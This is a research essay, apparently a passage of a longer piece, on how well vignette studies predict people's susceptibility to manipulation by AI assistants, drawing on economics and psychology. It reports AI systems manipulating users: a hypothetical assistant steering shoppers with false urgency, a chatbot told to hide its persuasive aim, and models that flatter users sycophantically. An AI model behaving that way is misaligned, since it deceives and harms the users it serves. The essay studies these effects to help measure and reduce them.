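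Schmidt and Bijmolt's low figure may have a similar explanation. They used the response ratio, which analysts usually average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values. In the invented example, this would give an average of 1.9 instead of 3.04. They also studied only private goods, but that probably matters less, since the median ratios in Atozou and colleagues' data were almost the same for private (1.41) and public goods (1.39).

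The spread of the ratios matters more than their average when correcting a new survey. In Atozou and colleagues' data, a tenth of the ratios for private goods were above 3.69. Dividing every survey result by the median ratio of 1.41 would leave the results in that tenth at least 2.6 times too high.

The evidence for predicting which surveys will be far off is poor. Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the amount people name. Their model predicts almost no bias for a hypothetical value of $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because a survey whose average came out high by chance will have both a high hypothetical value and a high ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more valuable products, but on most other factors the analyses conflict. Atozou and colleagues compared six earlier analyses and found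 that the bias was smaller for private goods in three, larger in one and not significantly different in another. Murphy and colleagues blame the lack of a theory of hypothetical bias, which leaves analysts little guidance on what to include in their models.

Even the direction of the bias can change. Haghani and colleagues cite transport research in which people usually value saving travel time less in surveys than on real journeys. They also note that respondents who think a company will use the survey to set prices may understate what they would pay.

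### How well do the corrections work?

The simplest correction, cheap talk, is to tell respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and ask them not to. According to Ohio State University, Penn and Hu found that it reduced the gap by 41 percent. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) reviewed 172 articles that published their cheap-talk scripts, and found that the scripts had little in common. In 10 percent of the articles, the script described the bias, explained it and discussed its implications, while in another 10 percent it did none of these. Of the twelve articles that tested whether the script worked, three found that it did and four had mixed results.

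Two of the three successful studies, one on chicken and beef and one on apples, compared only hypothetical surveys with and without the script. The script lowered people's answers, but nobody paid for anything, so these studies can't show that the lower answers were more accurate.

Another approach is to ask people how certain they are after they answer, and to count a "yes" only if its certainty reaches some cut-off. Ohio State University reports that this removed 99 percent of the gap. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because a researcher who knows how many people really paid can pick the cut-off that gives the right answer. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would buy a product, and 30 out of another 100 do buy it. If 30 of the 60 rated their certainty at 8 out of 10 or higher, a cut-off of 8 removes the gap completely. Someone studying a new product has no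 sales to compare with, so they can't know whether 8 is still the right cut-off.

Researchers can also make the answers consequential by giving respondents reason to believe that their answers could affect what they pay or what a government or company does. This removed 95 percent of the gap in Penn and Hu's analysis. In a survey about a public project, respondents might learn that officials will use the results and that everyone would have to pay if the project went ahead. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that, under these conditions, economists consider a single yes-or-no question enough to make it in respondents' interest to answer honestly. But researchers learn little from one yes or no about how much a person would pay, so the estimates can be imprecise. For ordinary products, researchers can announce that they will pick one of the respondent's choices at random and carry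 it out, which gives the respondent a reason to take every choice seriously.

In a study of 299 people reported in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, many of those who read standard instructions for hypothetical payment still expected real money. Some experiments that found no hypothetical bias may therefore have compared two groups that both expected to be paid.

Two analyses seem to disagree about choice formats, which ask people to choose instead of naming a price, but they classify the methods differently. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice formats, possibly because people can see the alternatives. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias when researchers inferred a product's value from choices among several products than when they asked about it directly. Murphy and colleagues count a question such as "Would you buy this for $20?" as a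 choice format, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. Both results could be correct if such questions produce little bias and choices among complex products produce more.

Overall, the corrections seem to help. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 in comparisons that used a correction and 1.58 in those that did not. These were different studies of different products, so other factors may have contributed, but economists valuing consumer products have good reason to use a correction.

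### From a price to the effect of an assistant

If a vignette study finds that an assistant that steers users would lead an extra 20 people in 100 to buy the worse vacuum cleaner, a safety team might divide by 1.35 and report about 15 in 100.

The most basic problem with this is that 1.35 is a ratio of prices, not of numbers of buyers. Murphy and colleagues excluded studies that reported only the percentage of people who said yes. Suppose the most that shoppers would really pay for a vacuum cleaner is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and they all overstate it by 35 percent. At a price of $20, 80 percent would buy it and 85 percent would say they would. At $80, 20 percent would buy it and 41 percent would say they would. The same overstatement barely changes the apparent number of buyers at $20 but roughly doubles it at $80.

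A correction for the number of buyers would still be a correction for a level, while susceptibility is an effect. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows that knowing the bias in a level does not reveal the bias in an effect. In terms of the vacuum cleaner, his model is:

share choosing the worse product = *a* + *b*₁·steering + *b*₂·hypothetical + *b*₃·(steering × hypothetical)

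Steering raises the share by *b*₁ when stakes are real and by *b*₁ + *b*₃ when they are hypothetical, so the error in the estimated effect is *b*₃. Most research on hypothetical bias varies only the stakes, so it cannot estimate *b*₃. If such a study included both steered and unsteered people, it would find an average bias of *b*₂ + *p* × *b*₃, where *p* is the proportion who were steered.

These two terms can cancel. In the earlier invented example where the vignette predicted average sales exactly, *b*₂ was 14 points, *b*₃ was −28 points, and half the people were steered, so the bias in the level was 14 + ½ × (−28) = 0. Yet the vignette underestimated the 30-point effect by 28 points.

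Fitzgerald also reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else. Fitzgerald's 2024 working paper gives these estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Experiment | Bias in the level | Bias in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing five euros, described as giving or as taking | +9.3 points (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
| Buying yogurt, in a virtual-reality shop or from a label or photo | +18 points (4) | +5 points (8) |
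| Estimating a number after seeing an arbitrary one | +6.0 points (2.3) | +0.02 per point of the arbitrary number (0.07) |

The experiment with arbitrary numbers is the closest to manipulation, because people would not defend the influence and may not notice it. Participants received a number based on their birth year and phone number, said whether the answer to a question was above or below it, and then estimated the answer. Such numbers tend to pull people's estimates towards them, an effect called anchoring. The pull was about the same with and without a reward for accuracy, which is encouraging for vignettes. But the estimate is imprecise. If two people's arbitrary numbers were 50 points apart, the lack of a reward could have changed the difference in their answers by anything from −6 to +8 points. Everyone also answered without a reward before answering with one, so practice could have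 hidden an effect of the reward.

None of the three biases in effects is statistically significant, so Fitzgerald's algebra is more persuasive than his data. Stronger evidence comes from *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025), which compared five field studies of nudges with hypothetical versions of them. Nudges are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. The researchers wrote four styles of scenario for each nudge and ran 20 experiments with 16,114 people in total. The scenarios nearly always got the direction of the effect right, but the estimated sizes varied so widely that the researchers consider them unreliable for cost-benefit analysis. A single correction would not fix the estimates, because the true effects did not all differ from the hypothetical ones by a similar factor.

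A correction for overstated purchases would also correct the difference between the two groups only if people overstated by the same factor with both assistants. If true shares of 10 and 30 percent were reported as 20 and 60, for example, halving the 40-point difference would give the correct 20. But false urgency could easily change that factor, since it puts pressure on someone who needs the product today and very little on someone reading about it.

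### Why manipulation is a harder case

A person asked about a mug can think about how much she wants it. Her answer may be careless or boastful, but she has a preference, and the corrections try to get her to report it more accurately. Manipulation changes the preference or which facts she considers. Even a perfectly honest answer from a vignette respondent who has not been manipulated would describe her original preference, not what she would want after a conversation with the assistant.

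This contrast is a matter of degree. Few people have a price in mind for saving a wetland, and Haghani and colleagues discuss evidence that even a random first choice can shape later ones. Respondents may therefore form some of their preferences during a valuation survey. But they at least know what they are being asked to value, whereas a manipulated shopper may not know that anything is influencing her.

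Each of these corrections has a problem when applied to manipulation. A cheap-talk script would have to tell respondents that people underestimate how easily an assistant can sway them. That warning could make them more guarded than a real shopper, or just encourage them to guess a higher number. Counting only confident answers would keep the people who are surest they would see through the manipulation, and there is no reason to think they are right. Choice formats would show respondents both vacuum cleaners, but steering often works by drawing attention away from the better one.

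Making the choice real is more promising. After reading the assistant's advice, respondents could choose a vacuum cleaner knowing that some of them would have to buy it. This should make their purchase decisions more realistic, but the advice would still be a response to somebody else's question. Higher stakes also don't always make people reason more carefully. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested the Allais paradox, in which people choose between gambles in ways that contradict the standard theory of rational choice, and found that raising the stakes made these contradictions more common.

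Correction factors from valuation studies could also make an estimate worse, because they are mostly designed to reduce answers that are too high. People who forecast their own susceptibility may well give answers that are too low. If respondents predict that 5 in 100 people would fall for a tactic and the true number is 20, dividing by 1.35 lowers the estimate to 3.7.

### Borrowing the method

Researchers can still use the economists' method of paired measurement if they pair effects instead of levels. This takes at least four groups. Two use a neutral assistant and two use a steering one, and within each pair, one group makes a hypothetical choice and the other a real one. Everything else stays the same. This design estimates *b*₃ for one tactic, one product and one population, and Fitzgerald warns against assuming that the estimate applies to others. The design also needs a large sample,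 like any comparison of two effects.

Studies should use different people for the hypothetical and real choices. Some valuation studies use the same people for both, which avoids differences between groups, but Haghani and colleagues note that people like to appear consistent. In meta-analyses, using the same people was associated with less bias in Murphy and colleagues' main model but more in Schmidt and Bijmolt's. In manipulation studies, someone who has already read about the assistant's tactic may recognise it when the choice is real.

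Researchers should compare real and hypothetical effects in dollars or percentage points, not in standard deviations. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014), in an addendum to Murphy and colleagues' analysis, found that the standard deviation of real values was on average about two-thirds that of hypothetical ones. Suppose an assistant raises what people would pay by $10 whether or not the money is real, and the standard deviation is $20 with real money and $30 with hypothetical money. The effect is then 0.5 standard deviations with real money and 0.33 without, so the vignette study would seem to underestimate the effect by a third even though it correctly measured the $10 increase.

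## Can people foresee how they will respond to manipulation?

In a self-forecast vignette, a respondent who says she would ignore the shopping assistant's advice may be sincere and still wrong. Rewarding her for honesty would not change her answer, because she already believes it.

Someone who reads a vignette and predicts how she would respond to manipulation could be wrong for several reasons. She makes the prediction calmly, with nobody waiting for her reply, and the vignette has alerted her to the tactic. She probably thinks she is harder to fool than other people. She also has to predict the effect of an influence that she might not notice while it was happening.

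Psychologists have studied the first two problems for decades, though mostly in cases of social pressure rather than manipulation. People under social pressure usually know that someone is pushing them, so their behaviour should be easier to predict.

### Refusing an authority

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had volunteers give what they believed were electric shocks to a person in another room. In his basic version, 65 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. A group of psychiatrists had predicted that fewer than 1 percent would do so, according to *Obedience to Authority*.

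However, the psychiatrists were forecasting other people's behaviour, and the size of their error depends on the version of the experiment. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource with the same title, reports that obedience ranged from 0 to 92.5 percent across Milgram's variations and averaged about 43 percent. A forecast of 1 percent would have been about right for the least obedient version. The variations changed details such as how close the victim was and whether the experimenter was present, which a written description can easily leave out and readers can easily skim over.

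*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, 2012) compared people's predictions of their own behaviour with what others did in the same situation. An experimenter described a dangerous study of sensory deprivation, then told students to write an enthusiastic message recruiting others to it. Of the 149 students, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported him. Of 138 other people who only predicted what they would do, 4 percent thought they would comply.

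Those two groups could have differed in other ways, but in a follow-up at the University of Palermo, *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) randomly assigned 600 students to six equal groups. In the group that only read about the request, 86 percent said they would refuse, while 21 percent refused in the group that faced the experimenter alone.

In another group, two actors posing as fellow students refused first, and 76 percent of the real students then refused too. The readers' forecast was therefore close to what people do when someone else has already refused. Perhaps readers imagine the request without the pressure that normally accompanies it. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also suggest that their own question, "What would you do?", may itself hint that something is wrong.

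### Calm readers

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, studied how well people foresee their emotions and actions. They asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexually harassing questions, such as whether women should wear bras to work. Sixty-two percent said they would confront him, and 68 percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question. Twenty-seven percent expected to feel angry, more than any other emotion, and only 2 percent expected to feel afraid.

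The researchers then interviewed 50 other women, who believed they were applying for a real research job, and asked some of them the same questions. These women reported fear rather than the anger the readers had expected, and they didn't behave as the readers had predicted either. A woman who expects to be angry will predict that she objects, but a frightened applicant has reason to keep the interviewer happy. Mind Hacks' *why women dont report sexual harassment* (2017) mentions that the women interviewed gave fake smiles, presumably to appease the interviewer.

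The written version also made the harassment more noticeable, because readers saw the three questions together, while the real interviewer scattered them among 13 ordinary ones. A vignette about an AI assistant similarly makes manipulation more noticeable when it reduces a long and mostly helpful conversation to its one manipulative sentence.

Kerry Kawakami and colleagues tried a more vivid vignette in an experiment that Yong (2009) describes in *People overestimate their reactions to racism*. Sixty volunteers, none of them Black, each sat in a room with a Black actor and a white actor. The Black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out. The white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racist slur. Later, each volunteer chose one of the two actors as a partner for a task.

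In the room, 63 percent of the volunteers chose the white actor. Another 60 people heard about the scene, and only 10 to 20 percent of them predicted that they would do the same. A further group watched a video shot from the volunteer's point of view, and 17 percent said they would choose the white actor, compared with 73 percent who did so in person. The people in the room were also no more upset by a racist comment than by silence, though with about 20 people in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

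Szekeres, Halperin and colleagues (2023) used a more realistic setup in *The aversive bystander effect whereby egalitarian bystanders overestimate the confrontation of prejudice*. Across four experiments, 1,116 people in the United States and Hungary watched what they believed was a live online game. Some saw a player treat a minority member unfairly and received a prejudiced message from him that they could answer. The others said whether they would have confronted him.

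In the last experiment, one group of forecasters saw the same insult but had no way to reply. In this group, 68 percent said they would have confronted the player, compared with 64 percent of forecasters who only read about the insult. Of the people who could reply, 24 percent did. Seeing the real event did not make the forecasts more accurate. The forecasters lacked the experience of having to find something to say in the moment. Szekeres and colleagues found that people with strong anti-prejudice values were less sure how to respond in the real situation than in the imagined one.

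The table shows the share of people who resisted, so where a result was reported as the share who complied or chose the white actor, the table gives the share who did not.

| Situation | Said they would resist | Resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical request, first experiment | 96% | 23% |
| Unethical request, Palermo | 86% | 21% |
| Racist comment, forecasters told about it | 80–90% | 37% |
| Racist comment, forecasters shown a video | 83% | 27% |
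| Insult to a Black player | 58% | 29% |
| Insult to a Muslim player | 50% | 45% |
| Insult to a Roma player | 70% | 20% |
| Insult to a Latino player | 66% | 24% |

The forecast for the insults to the Black and Muslim players is the average answer on a 0-to-100 scale, not the share of people who said yes.

### When forecasts come close

The overestimate did not replicate in the experiment with the Muslim player, where the five-point gap was not statistically significant. Szekeres and colleagues point out that participants there risked almost nothing by replying, because they did not expect to meet the prejudiced player again. In the other three experiments, the prejudiced person could later take part in a game with them or withhold money from them. The researchers also thought the insult might have been more blatant than in their first experiment. But they used blatant insults in the two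 later experiments too, and participants rarely confronted those.

The burden of acting therefore seems the better explanation, although the experiments also differed in their participants and in the group insulted. This explanation fits Petzold and Wolbring's view that vignettes fail when the approved action is burdensome. It suggests that people using an AI assistant might predict quite well whether they would close a pop-up, but badly whether they would spend an evening checking a recommendation.

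Even the accurate forecast was accurate only on average. People who cared more about avoiding prejudice towards Muslims were much more likely to say they would confront the player, but the researchers detected no difference in how likely they were to do it. The same was true in the other three experiments. A safety team using such forecasts to find the users most at risk would mostly be measuring people's values rather than their susceptibility.

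People can also be wrong about what will cause their behaviour. *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, an article from Chicago Booth, reports that people overrated the importance of organisational factors in whistle-blowing and were poor at predicting how much concern for others and loyalty mattered. If a factorial survey asked them to forecast their own behaviour, the largest effects would probably appear for the wrong features.

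People also sometimes underestimate how well they will cope. In *The Zoom solution*, an experiment on video calls between people with opposing views, participants found their conversations less stressful and more enjoyable than they had predicted, by more than a standard deviation on each measure. People may also overestimate how unpleasant a pushy assistant would be. If so, some people who say they would leave the conversation would find it pleasant enough to stay.

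### Thinking oneself the exception

Telling people how others behaved may not correct their overconfident forecasts about themselves. Evidence on Milgram's experiment suggests that it changes their forecasts about other people instead. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, showed 564 Poles a six-minute presentation of the procedure, then asked for the last switch that they and the average person would press. Their answers averaged 102 volts for themselves and 182 volts for the average person.

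Both figures are too low. In Milgram's experiment, 65 percent of volunteers went to 450 volts, so the average maximum shock must have been at least 293 volts, even if everyone else had stopped at once. Across his variations, 43 percent went that far, which would still put the average at 194 volts or more.

Eighty-nine of the Poles already knew of the experiment. They expected the average person to go up to 203 volts, while those who did not know of it expected 161. But when forecasting their own behavior, those who knew gave a figure of 111 volts, which was not significantly different from the 94 volts given by those who did not.

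Those 89 people may have been unusual in other ways, so a randomised version is more convincing. Mazzocco and Reitler (2025), in *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, had 414 adults read a first-person account of the experiment, and told half of them that 65 percent of Milgram's participants had obeyed completely. On a dial from 1 to 31 (complete obedience), people placed themselves at about 7 and the average person at about 12, according to The Jerusalem Post. Learning the true result raised their forecasts for the average person, but Mazzocco and Reitler report that it made no significant difference to their forecasts for themselves.

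*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin et al., 2002) found that people tend to believe deceptive advertising affects others more than themselves. Training people to spot such advertising worked best when the researchers first showed them that an advertisement had just fooled them.

So a cheap-talk script about AI manipulation would probably do little to make self-forecasts more accurate. Asking how many of 100 other users would fall for a tactic should produce more accurate estimates, though judging by the Polish figures, they would still be too low. Showing people their own vulnerability might help more, but it would also teach them to resist, leaving the researcher with an unusually wary sample.

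### Influence that people do not notice

The women in the job interviews knew that the questions were inappropriate. A shopper whose assistant asks only about battery life may notice nothing wrong, so she would have no experience to base a forecast on. In a related explanation of Kawakami's results, the British Psychological Society says that people may forecast from their conscious attitudes but act on attitudes they are unaware of.

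In an early example with AI, Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people's judgments, and that people underestimated how much it did, even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot. Participants estimated this influence after the event, which ought to be easier than predicting it.

In a larger experiment from August 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Among people who received no warning, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and 98% knew they had been talking to an AI. On seven-point scales, they averaged about 4.6 for awareness of a persuasion attempt but only about 2.6 for agreement that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them.

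Many people noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and changed their minds anyway. Their low ratings for manipulation may have been reasonable, since the chatbot's instructions were to argue from facts and evidence, and only its purpose was hidden. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them without knowing how much it changed their views, and they would need to know that to forecast their responses.

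Some website designs, such as a large button for accepting an offer and a faint link for declining it, steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. These designs are called "dark patterns". Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested them in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) by offering people a dubious subscription service. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it, but only the aggressive ones provoked a backlash. People forecasting their own response would probably look for the point at which they would get annoyed, and they would not find one in the mild designs.

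### What a warning changes

The remaining problem, the warning that a vignette gives by explaining a tactic, would affect even a person with perfect self-knowledge.

Before chatbots were common, research on phishing, in which criminals use fake messages or websites to obtain passwords, showed the effect of warning participants. In *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), Kathryn Parsons and colleagues asked 117 people to sort through emails while playing an office worker, and told only half of them that the study was about phishing. That half handled the phishing emails better and took longer over their decisions.

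Role-play can also make people too careless. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Stuart Schechter and colleagues had bank customers log in to a banking site that showed increasingly alarming signs of being insecure. Those playing a role behaved less securely than those using their own accounts, presumably because they had no money of their own to lose. Since a scenario can also make people too careful by alerting them, a researcher can't tell which error is larger just from knowing that the scenario was hypothetical.

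Two sets of experiments with AI in 2026 directly measured the effect of a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned participants to three groups, all of which talked with the same chatbot.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

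The label alone made practically no difference, which is unsurprising because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the intent cut the change by about half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also report that the disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each issue had only about eight people in each group, so the researchers used a method that pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average. When the average effect is large, that method can easily make every estimate point the same way. The average reduction is much more certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.2 points compared with the group with no label.

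In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (September 2026) tested a vaguer warning, which said that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present information selectively. It did not describe what the chatbot in the study would do. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent. The vaguer warning alone reduced it by 46 percent, although its effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment.

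Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This had no significant additional effect, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out an extra benefit of a point or two. The effect of the general warning is more troubling for vignette research because it suggests that a study can put people on their guard without revealing the tactic. A consent form that mentions AI manipulation might be enough. Researchers could not easily detect this problem by asking participants how much they trusted AI, because the warnings had no significant effect on trust.

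Both experiments tested only political persuasion, and much of it relied on evidence rather than tricks. Neither had a group that skipped the conversation, so some of the change in people's views may have had other causes, though this does not affect the comparisons between warned and unwarned people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it. Still, the two teams used different chatbots and warnings in different countries, and both found a reduction of about half.

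Participants who were warned by seeing the chatbot's instructions still moved by 6.3 points, so anyone who expects to be safe once a trick has been explained is probably too optimistic. Only 79 percent recalled the disclosure correctly, so some had missed or forgotten it. An exploratory analysis estimated that the disclosure reduced the change by 8.6 points among people who took it in, which would leave a change of about 4.5 points. Those people are the better comparison for vignette readers, who can hardly miss the tactic.

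Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot moves unwarned users by 12 points and warned users by 6, and that people who read a vignette describing its tactics predict a change of 2. Their forecast is 10 points too low for ordinary users, who get no warning. Four of those points are the readers' misjudgment of their own response, because the vignette warned them and the correct forecast was therefore 6. The other 6 points are the effect of the warning itself, and would remain even if people predicted their own responses perfectly. Researchers can separate the two errors only by running live conversations with and without the warning.

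After the disclosure, people also rated the chatbot as more manipulative, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had found similar disapproval with earlier vignettes that stated the persuasive intent openly. The vignettes therefore seem a fair guide to how people judge such a campaign once they know what it is doing, but they are a poor guide to how people react when they do not know. People who had not been told rated the acceptability of the campaign's methods at about 4.9 out of 7.

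If regulators made companies disclose a chatbot's intent, a vignette that stated the intent would be closer to real use. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, but that information made no difference in the experiment.

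## Does an AI's influence look the same in a vignette as in a live conversation?

An exposure vignette avoids the problems of self-forecasting because it directly measures people's reactions to an AI's reply. But people who read the reply in a vignette may still react differently from people who had the conversation. To measure the difference, researchers need to test the same kind of influence in both settings.

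Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users or flatter them too much, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Sycophancy becomes manipulation when approval replaces reasons, and the flattering AI in their live study gave users few reasons. Fewer than 10 percent of its replies considered the other person's point of view.

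### Reading a flattering reply and receiving one

For their first vignette study, Cheng and colleagues took four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. In one dilemma, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The sister-in-law hears about it and cries for the rest of the day.

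Each of the 804 participants imagined being the poster and read one AI reply, in a plain or chatty style, that either approved of the poster's behaviour or criticised it. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, and afterwards rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

The journal version added a second vignette study, in which 801 people read the plain replies and half believed a human had written them.

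In the live study, 800 people each talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings, on seven-point scales, were with the approving AI than with the critical one.

| | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live study |
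|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Each effect had the same direction in all three studies, but its size varied. We can measure the difference with a calibration ratio, which is the effect in the more realistic study divided by the effect in the matched vignette study. Compared with the first vignette study, the ratio is 1.04 / 2.04 = 0.51 for belief in being right and 0.49 / 1.45 = 0.34 for willingness to repair, so the live effects were about a half and a third as large. Allowing for sampling error, a rough estimate of the range is 0.4 to 0.6 for the first ratio and 0.15 to 0.5 for the second.

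When the live study is compared with the second vignette study instead, the ratios rise to 0.68 and 0.48. The second vignette study used the same dilemmas and plain replies as the first, yet the replies' effect on belief in being right fell from 2.07 points to 1.53, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. Believing that a human wrote the reply made no significant difference, so that doesn't explain the drop. The drop between these two nearly identical vignette studies is therefore about half as large as the drop from the first vignette study to the live one.

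### Was it the praise or the criticism that had less effect?

Each effect in the table is a difference between two groups, so it could shrink because either the approving AI or the critical AI moved people less. The approximate group averages, worked out from the percentages and regression results that Cheng and colleagues published, help separate these explanations.

| | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live study |
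|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, approving AI | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Belief in being right, critical AI | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Willingness to repair, approving AI | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Willingness to repair, critical AI | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

People who received approval were about equally convinced that they were right in all three studies. Nearly all of the difference between the vignette and live results came from people who received criticism. Vignette readers accepted that they had been in the wrong, while people discussing their own conflicts stayed near the middle of the scale. The gap between the two groups in willingness to repair was smaller in the live study, because people who received approval were more willing than in the vignette studies and people who received criticism were less willing.

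So the ratio of one half doesn't show that flattery is half as effective on real users. To measure the effect of flattery alone, the studies would have needed a group that saw no AI response, and none had one. Cheng and colleagues note that they had no neutral condition, and that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

The missing baseline could greatly change the ratio of the live effect to the vignette effect. Suppose that without an AI, vignette readers would have rated themselves at 4.0 and people with their own conflicts at 4.8. Flattery would have added 1.3 points in the first vignette study and 0.3 in the live conversations, a ratio of about 0.2. If both groups would instead have rated themselves at 4.5, flattery would have added 0.8 and 0.6 points, a ratio of 0.75.

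The choice of comparison AI also matters in practice to a safety team. Given the same conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users' actions about as often as the experimental flattering AI did, so the flattering AI resembles products people were using. The critical AI had instructions to find fault with everyone, which makes it unlike any likely replacement for those products.

### What else differed between the studies

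The vignette and live studies differed in much more than whether people could reply to the AI. There are several other differences in the detailed methods in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint that could have made the live effects smaller.

The two studies used different conflicts. The forum had judged the vignette posters to be in the wrong, so a critical reply could point to something they had clearly done. For the live study, the researchers sought ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts in which either side might have a case, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. An AI that called such behaviour morally unacceptable may have been unconvincing because it was wrong. The researchers also screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited, mostly or entirely because they had no similar enough conflict to discuss.

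People also knew far more about their own conflicts. A vignette reader has one paragraph about the quarrel and no history with the people in it, so the AI's verdict is much of the information she has. Someone who fell out with her sister last year has had months to decide who was to blame. She may also have apologised already, in which case an AI can do little to change her answer about whether she should apologise.

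The replies differed too. Vignette readers saw a single paragraph that opened with a verdict. The live AI had eight rounds to make its case but was instructed not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one. A critical AI that could not bring up an apology first would probably encourage one less, which might explain why the ratio was lower for repair than for belief.

The order of the tasks also differed. Before giving their ratings, vignette readers wrote a message to the other person explaining why they were in the right or in the wrong. They may then have given more extreme ratings to match the position they had just defended. Live participants wrote only about their impression of the AI.

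Even without all these differences, the ratio would compare one set of stated intentions with another. Nobody checked whether live participants later apologised to anyone. The closest evidence of behaviour came from an exploratory analysis of the messages. Of the people who had received criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval. But the messages had no real recipient, and participants gave up nothing by writing them. Experiments that ask people for money or a signature come closer to measuring real behaviour.

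Halving the result of another vignette study because of these ratios would therefore be a mistake. Two of the likely reasons for the smaller live effect, a firm prior opinion and a personal history, may not apply to someone buying a vacuum cleaner. A shopper who has just started looking may know as little about the two models as a vignette reader does.

### Who was affected

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether flattery affected some people more than others. In the first vignette study, flattery strengthened people's belief that they were right, and this effect was larger among those with favourable attitudes towards AI. They found no reliable sign of this difference in the live study.

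The results for willingness to repair were more consistent, although the researchers do not emphasise them. For each extra point on the scale of attitudes towards AI, flattery reduced willingness to repair by a further 0.21 points in the vignette study and 0.20 points in the live study. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of traits tested. Still, because two separate samples agreed so closely, this pattern is more likely to be real than those for most of the other traits they examined.

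The vignette was worse at showing who was willing to make amends in general. Older participants were slightly more willing than younger ones in the vignette study but slightly less willing in the live study, and both differences were statistically significant. Age may affect people's judgment of a stranger's quarrel differently from their judgment of their own.

### Opinions of the AI

People's opinions of the AI seemed to carry over from the vignette to the live study much better than the AI's effects on them did. In both the first vignette study and the live study, participants rated the approving AI's replies 9 percent higher in quality than the critical AI's and were 13 percent more willing to use the approving AI again.

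This makes sense, because a reader and a user can both judge the quality of the text in front of them, and neither has a long-held opinion about it. But the close match depends partly on how the researchers combined the two styles of reply, so the next table separates them, using the preprint's regression results. Each figure is the increase in a rating when the AI approved of the user's behaviour instead of criticising it.

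| | Vignette, plain style | Vignette, chatty style | Live study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.45 |

The live results fall between the two styles on every measure. For quality, the calibration ratio would be 0.7 with only the plain replies and about 2 with only the chatty ones. The estimated differences between styles are imprecise, and only the difference in moral trust was statistically significant after correction, but a study that used only one style would probably have matched the live results less well. The chatty style may have helped the critical AI most, because it made the criticism read like honesty from a friend.

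The second vignette study gives another reason not to measure an AI's influence by people's opinions of it. People who believed a human wrote the reply rated the writer's moral trustworthiness 1.09 points higher than those who believed an AI wrote it. The approving reply still changed both groups' views of the conflict by similar amounts, although the study could have missed a modest difference.

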